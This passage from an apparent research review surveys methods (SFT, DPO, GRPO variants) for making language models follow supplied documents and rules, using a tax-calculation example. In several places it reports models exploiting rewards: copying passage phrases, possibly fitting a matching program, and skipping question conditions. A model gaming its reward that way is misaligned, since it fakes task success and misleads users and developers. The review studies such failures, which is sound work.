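| Training | ConFiQA | FaithEval (multiple choice) | FollowRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 52.0% | 44.8% |
| SFT on the same 10,000 questions | 70.3% | 43.0% | 21.0% |
| DPO on faithful and unfaithful answers | 72.9% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
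| Their version of GRPO | 80.9% | 74.6% | 51.7% |

SFT and DPO improved results on ConFiQA but lowered the score on FaithEval. The answer format may explain some of this, because both methods used short answers for training and FaithEval is multiple choice. The GRPO model also wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

When Si and colleagues used ordinary GRPO and rewarded only short answers, the model began copying phrases from the passage even when the task called for full sentences. Its score for long-answer quality fell from 64.3 to 23.5. In their own version of GRPO, the model writes both a long and a short answer. They score the long answer by checking whether the model can find the right short answer from it without the passage. This raised the quality score to 79.7, and the model kept its ability to answer factual questions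 without a passage.

Replacing the false passages with true ones lowered average accuracy on short answers from 73.1% to 67.8%. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes the likely reason, citing earlier work. Fine-tuning on questions a model can answer from memory makes it rely more on memory, and examples that contradict its memory counteract this. Varying the card values during training probably helped for the same reason.

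Whether a model should follow its prompt depends on what the prompt contains. Search results can be wrong, and *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) proposes training models to keep their previously learned answer when a retrieved passage is misleading. But a statute in the prompt determines the right answer, so a model trained to reject passages that contradict its learned answers could do worse on a tax law that the legislature has just amended.

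Si and colleagues tested models by replacing one fact with another, such as the country where a video game originated. A changed tax threshold is harder to follow because the model has to use it correctly through several later steps. The results from Si and colleagues show that training can make a model rely on supplied text over memory, but not that it will apply an unfamiliar rule correctly.

### When a familiar rule stops working

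Rewarding correct answers could also make a model rely more on familiar rules, because following them usually earns the reward. *ConvMem* (2026) gives a possible example, in which an agent trained with reinforcement learning answered "Levni Yilmaz" although the document said "Lev Yilmaz". The answer key also said "Levni Yilmaz", so the agent may have memorised that answer. A single case can't show how often this happens.

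Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied the question with small models that they trained from scratch on a puzzle game. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a different tool, such as a hammer. If a share *ν* of the locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after *k* failures of the key is

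$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

With *ν* at 5%, the probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is better above about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching the probabilities. After GRPO, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. They switched less when the key was still the better choice and more when it wasn't, so GRPO didn't simply reinforce the familiar action.

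The result reversed when the models had rarely seen the switch in pretraining. When the hammer appeared in at most one of every 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 training runs learned to use it. Training reduced the small chance of switching by a quarter to a half. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed by estimating, before training, how many groups of attempts would contain at least one win with the hammer. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of succeeding. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared once in 232 decisions.

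A tax model could get stuck in the same way. If it nearly always treats the reduction as a smooth 5%, and most incomes in the training cases are whole thousands, it will usually get the right tax, and GRPO will reinforce that reading. The comparison is loose because the largest models in the experiment had only 85 million parameters and learned about the change from failed attempts, not from a written rule.

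### Rewarding supported steps

If a correct answer can come from bad reasoning, developers can reward the reasoning too. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions that require combining facts from several documents. A verifier checks whether each step uses only the evidence needed for the answer. In a rollout with a positive advantage, steps that pass this check get full weight and steps that fail get a smaller weight, *α*. In other rollouts the weights are reversed, so the penalty falls mainly on the steps that fail.

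In the tax example, suppose a rollout correctly works out the $3,500 excess and then miscounts the reductions. The correct step would be penalised only slightly, whereas ordinary GRPO discourages every step in a failed rollout equally.

Gui and colleagues also let the model say that it doesn't know. If the model originally got a share *x*₀ of the questions right and a share *y*₀ wrong, a correct response earns *y*₀, an unnecessary refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *x*₀. When the documents contain the answer, answering pays only if the model's chance of being right is above

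$$\frac{x_0}{x_0 + y_0}$$

A model that starts with 60% of questions right and 30% wrong needs a chance above two-thirds of being correct to benefit from guessing. One that starts with 10% right and 80% wrong needs only a one-in-nine chance, so the incentive to guess is stronger for a weak model. That would be a poor incentive for tax returns, where a wrong figure can cost more than no figure.

Compared with earlier methods that used verifiable rewards, this training lowered the share of wrong answers by an average of 4.7 points and raised the share of correct ones by 1.6. The proportion of supported steps rose by 31.1% on tasks like those in training and by 6.5% on others. However, the verifier checks what evidence a step uses, not whether the step follows from it, so a step that cites the deduction rule and counts three reductions could pass even if that count doesn't follow from the rule.

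*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) proposes a different method with the same name. When this method detects an unfaithful step, it cuts off the reasoning there and has the model continue from the sound part. In the tax example, this would produce two solutions that share the $3,500 excess and differ from the count onwards, but it also requires a way to detect the miscount.

Rewards for citing evidence have had mixed success:

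- *GLoC-EHR* (2026) trained a model to cite patients' records in clinical reasoning. The share of unsupported citations fell from 58% after SFT to 44% after GRPO with a reward for evidence. Without that reward, GRPO left the share at about its SFT level. The same matching program supplied the reward and the score, so some of the gain may come from learning what the program accepts.
- In *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), three people reviewed 100 questions that two models had both answered correctly. They judged the cited evidence sufficient in 97.3% of cases after training with an evidence reward and 92.6% after ordinary GRPO.
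- *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that search agents became more accurate as well as more faithful when training rewarded their intermediate steps.

The 92.6% shows that rewarding only the answer can produce well-supported reasoning when the answer is hard to reach any other way. Such a reward works less well when the model can take a shortcut. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes search agents that, after ordinary GRPO, found an answer fitting the last few conditions in a question and didn't check the others. A model calculating baggage fees could similarly apply the general charge without checking whether a bag is oversized.

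### Changing the rule text

Another way to test whether a model uses a rule is to edit the rule and see how the model's answer changes. Exact calculations suit this test because every edit has a known effect. If the threshold in the running example rises from $60,000 to $62,000, the excess falls to $1,500, the deduction shrinks twice instead of four times, and the tax becomes $11,650. Moving the reduction clause to the top of the law, or adding a rule about a credit the taxpayer can't claim, should leave the tax at the original $11,675.

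Most published tests ask models for verdicts rather than amounts. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) asked five open models whether cases complied with regulations or platform policies in 20 areas. Deleting the rule changed only 5.3% of verdicts. Replacing "must" and "shall" with "must not" and "shall not" changed 7.0%, and substituting a rule from a different area changed 8.2%.

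These figures don't prove that the models ignored the rules. The four general-purpose models were about 90% to 92% accurate with the rule and within four points of that without it, so they could usually reach the right verdict from the facts of the case or knowledge from pretraining. Each also got between 94 and 187 cases right with the rule but wrong without it. Sadhu and colleagues report that the models followed the rule closely in these cases, which the researchers had selected because removing the rule changed the models' answers. The fifth model, a safety classifier called Llama Guard, answered "compliant" in almost every case and was only 51% accurate.

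Models respond more strongly when an edit to a rule clearly changes what it allows. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models that judge content against a written safety policy. Replacing a strict threshold with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction.

Rewording the policy without changing its meaning altered up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal variation between runs. Such rewording in cases with a clear answer accounted for 18–43% of all the changes. Some rewrites moved an exception to the front of the policy. Excluding those lowered the range only to 15–34%, so clause order wasn't the main cause.

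*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that eight models' decisions under explicit institutional rules hardly changed when the researchers added irrelevant personal stories. In immigration cases, the average shift was 0.8 percentage points. Seven of the eight models also followed a one-line instruction that reversed the decision rule, which suggests that their stability didn't come from ignoring the prompt. Sadhu's results may differ because "must not" in a long regulation is easier to overlook than a one-line reversal.

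Irrelevant rules may cause more trouble than irrelevant stories. When Yu and colleagues gave models 200 rules, one model applied several rules about individual risks but left out the rule that combined their results into the amounts owed. Another applied one rule correctly but ignored its result when evaluating the later rules. These examples don't show how much of the difficulty came from the extra rules. Measuring that would require asking the same questions with only the relevant rules in the prompt.
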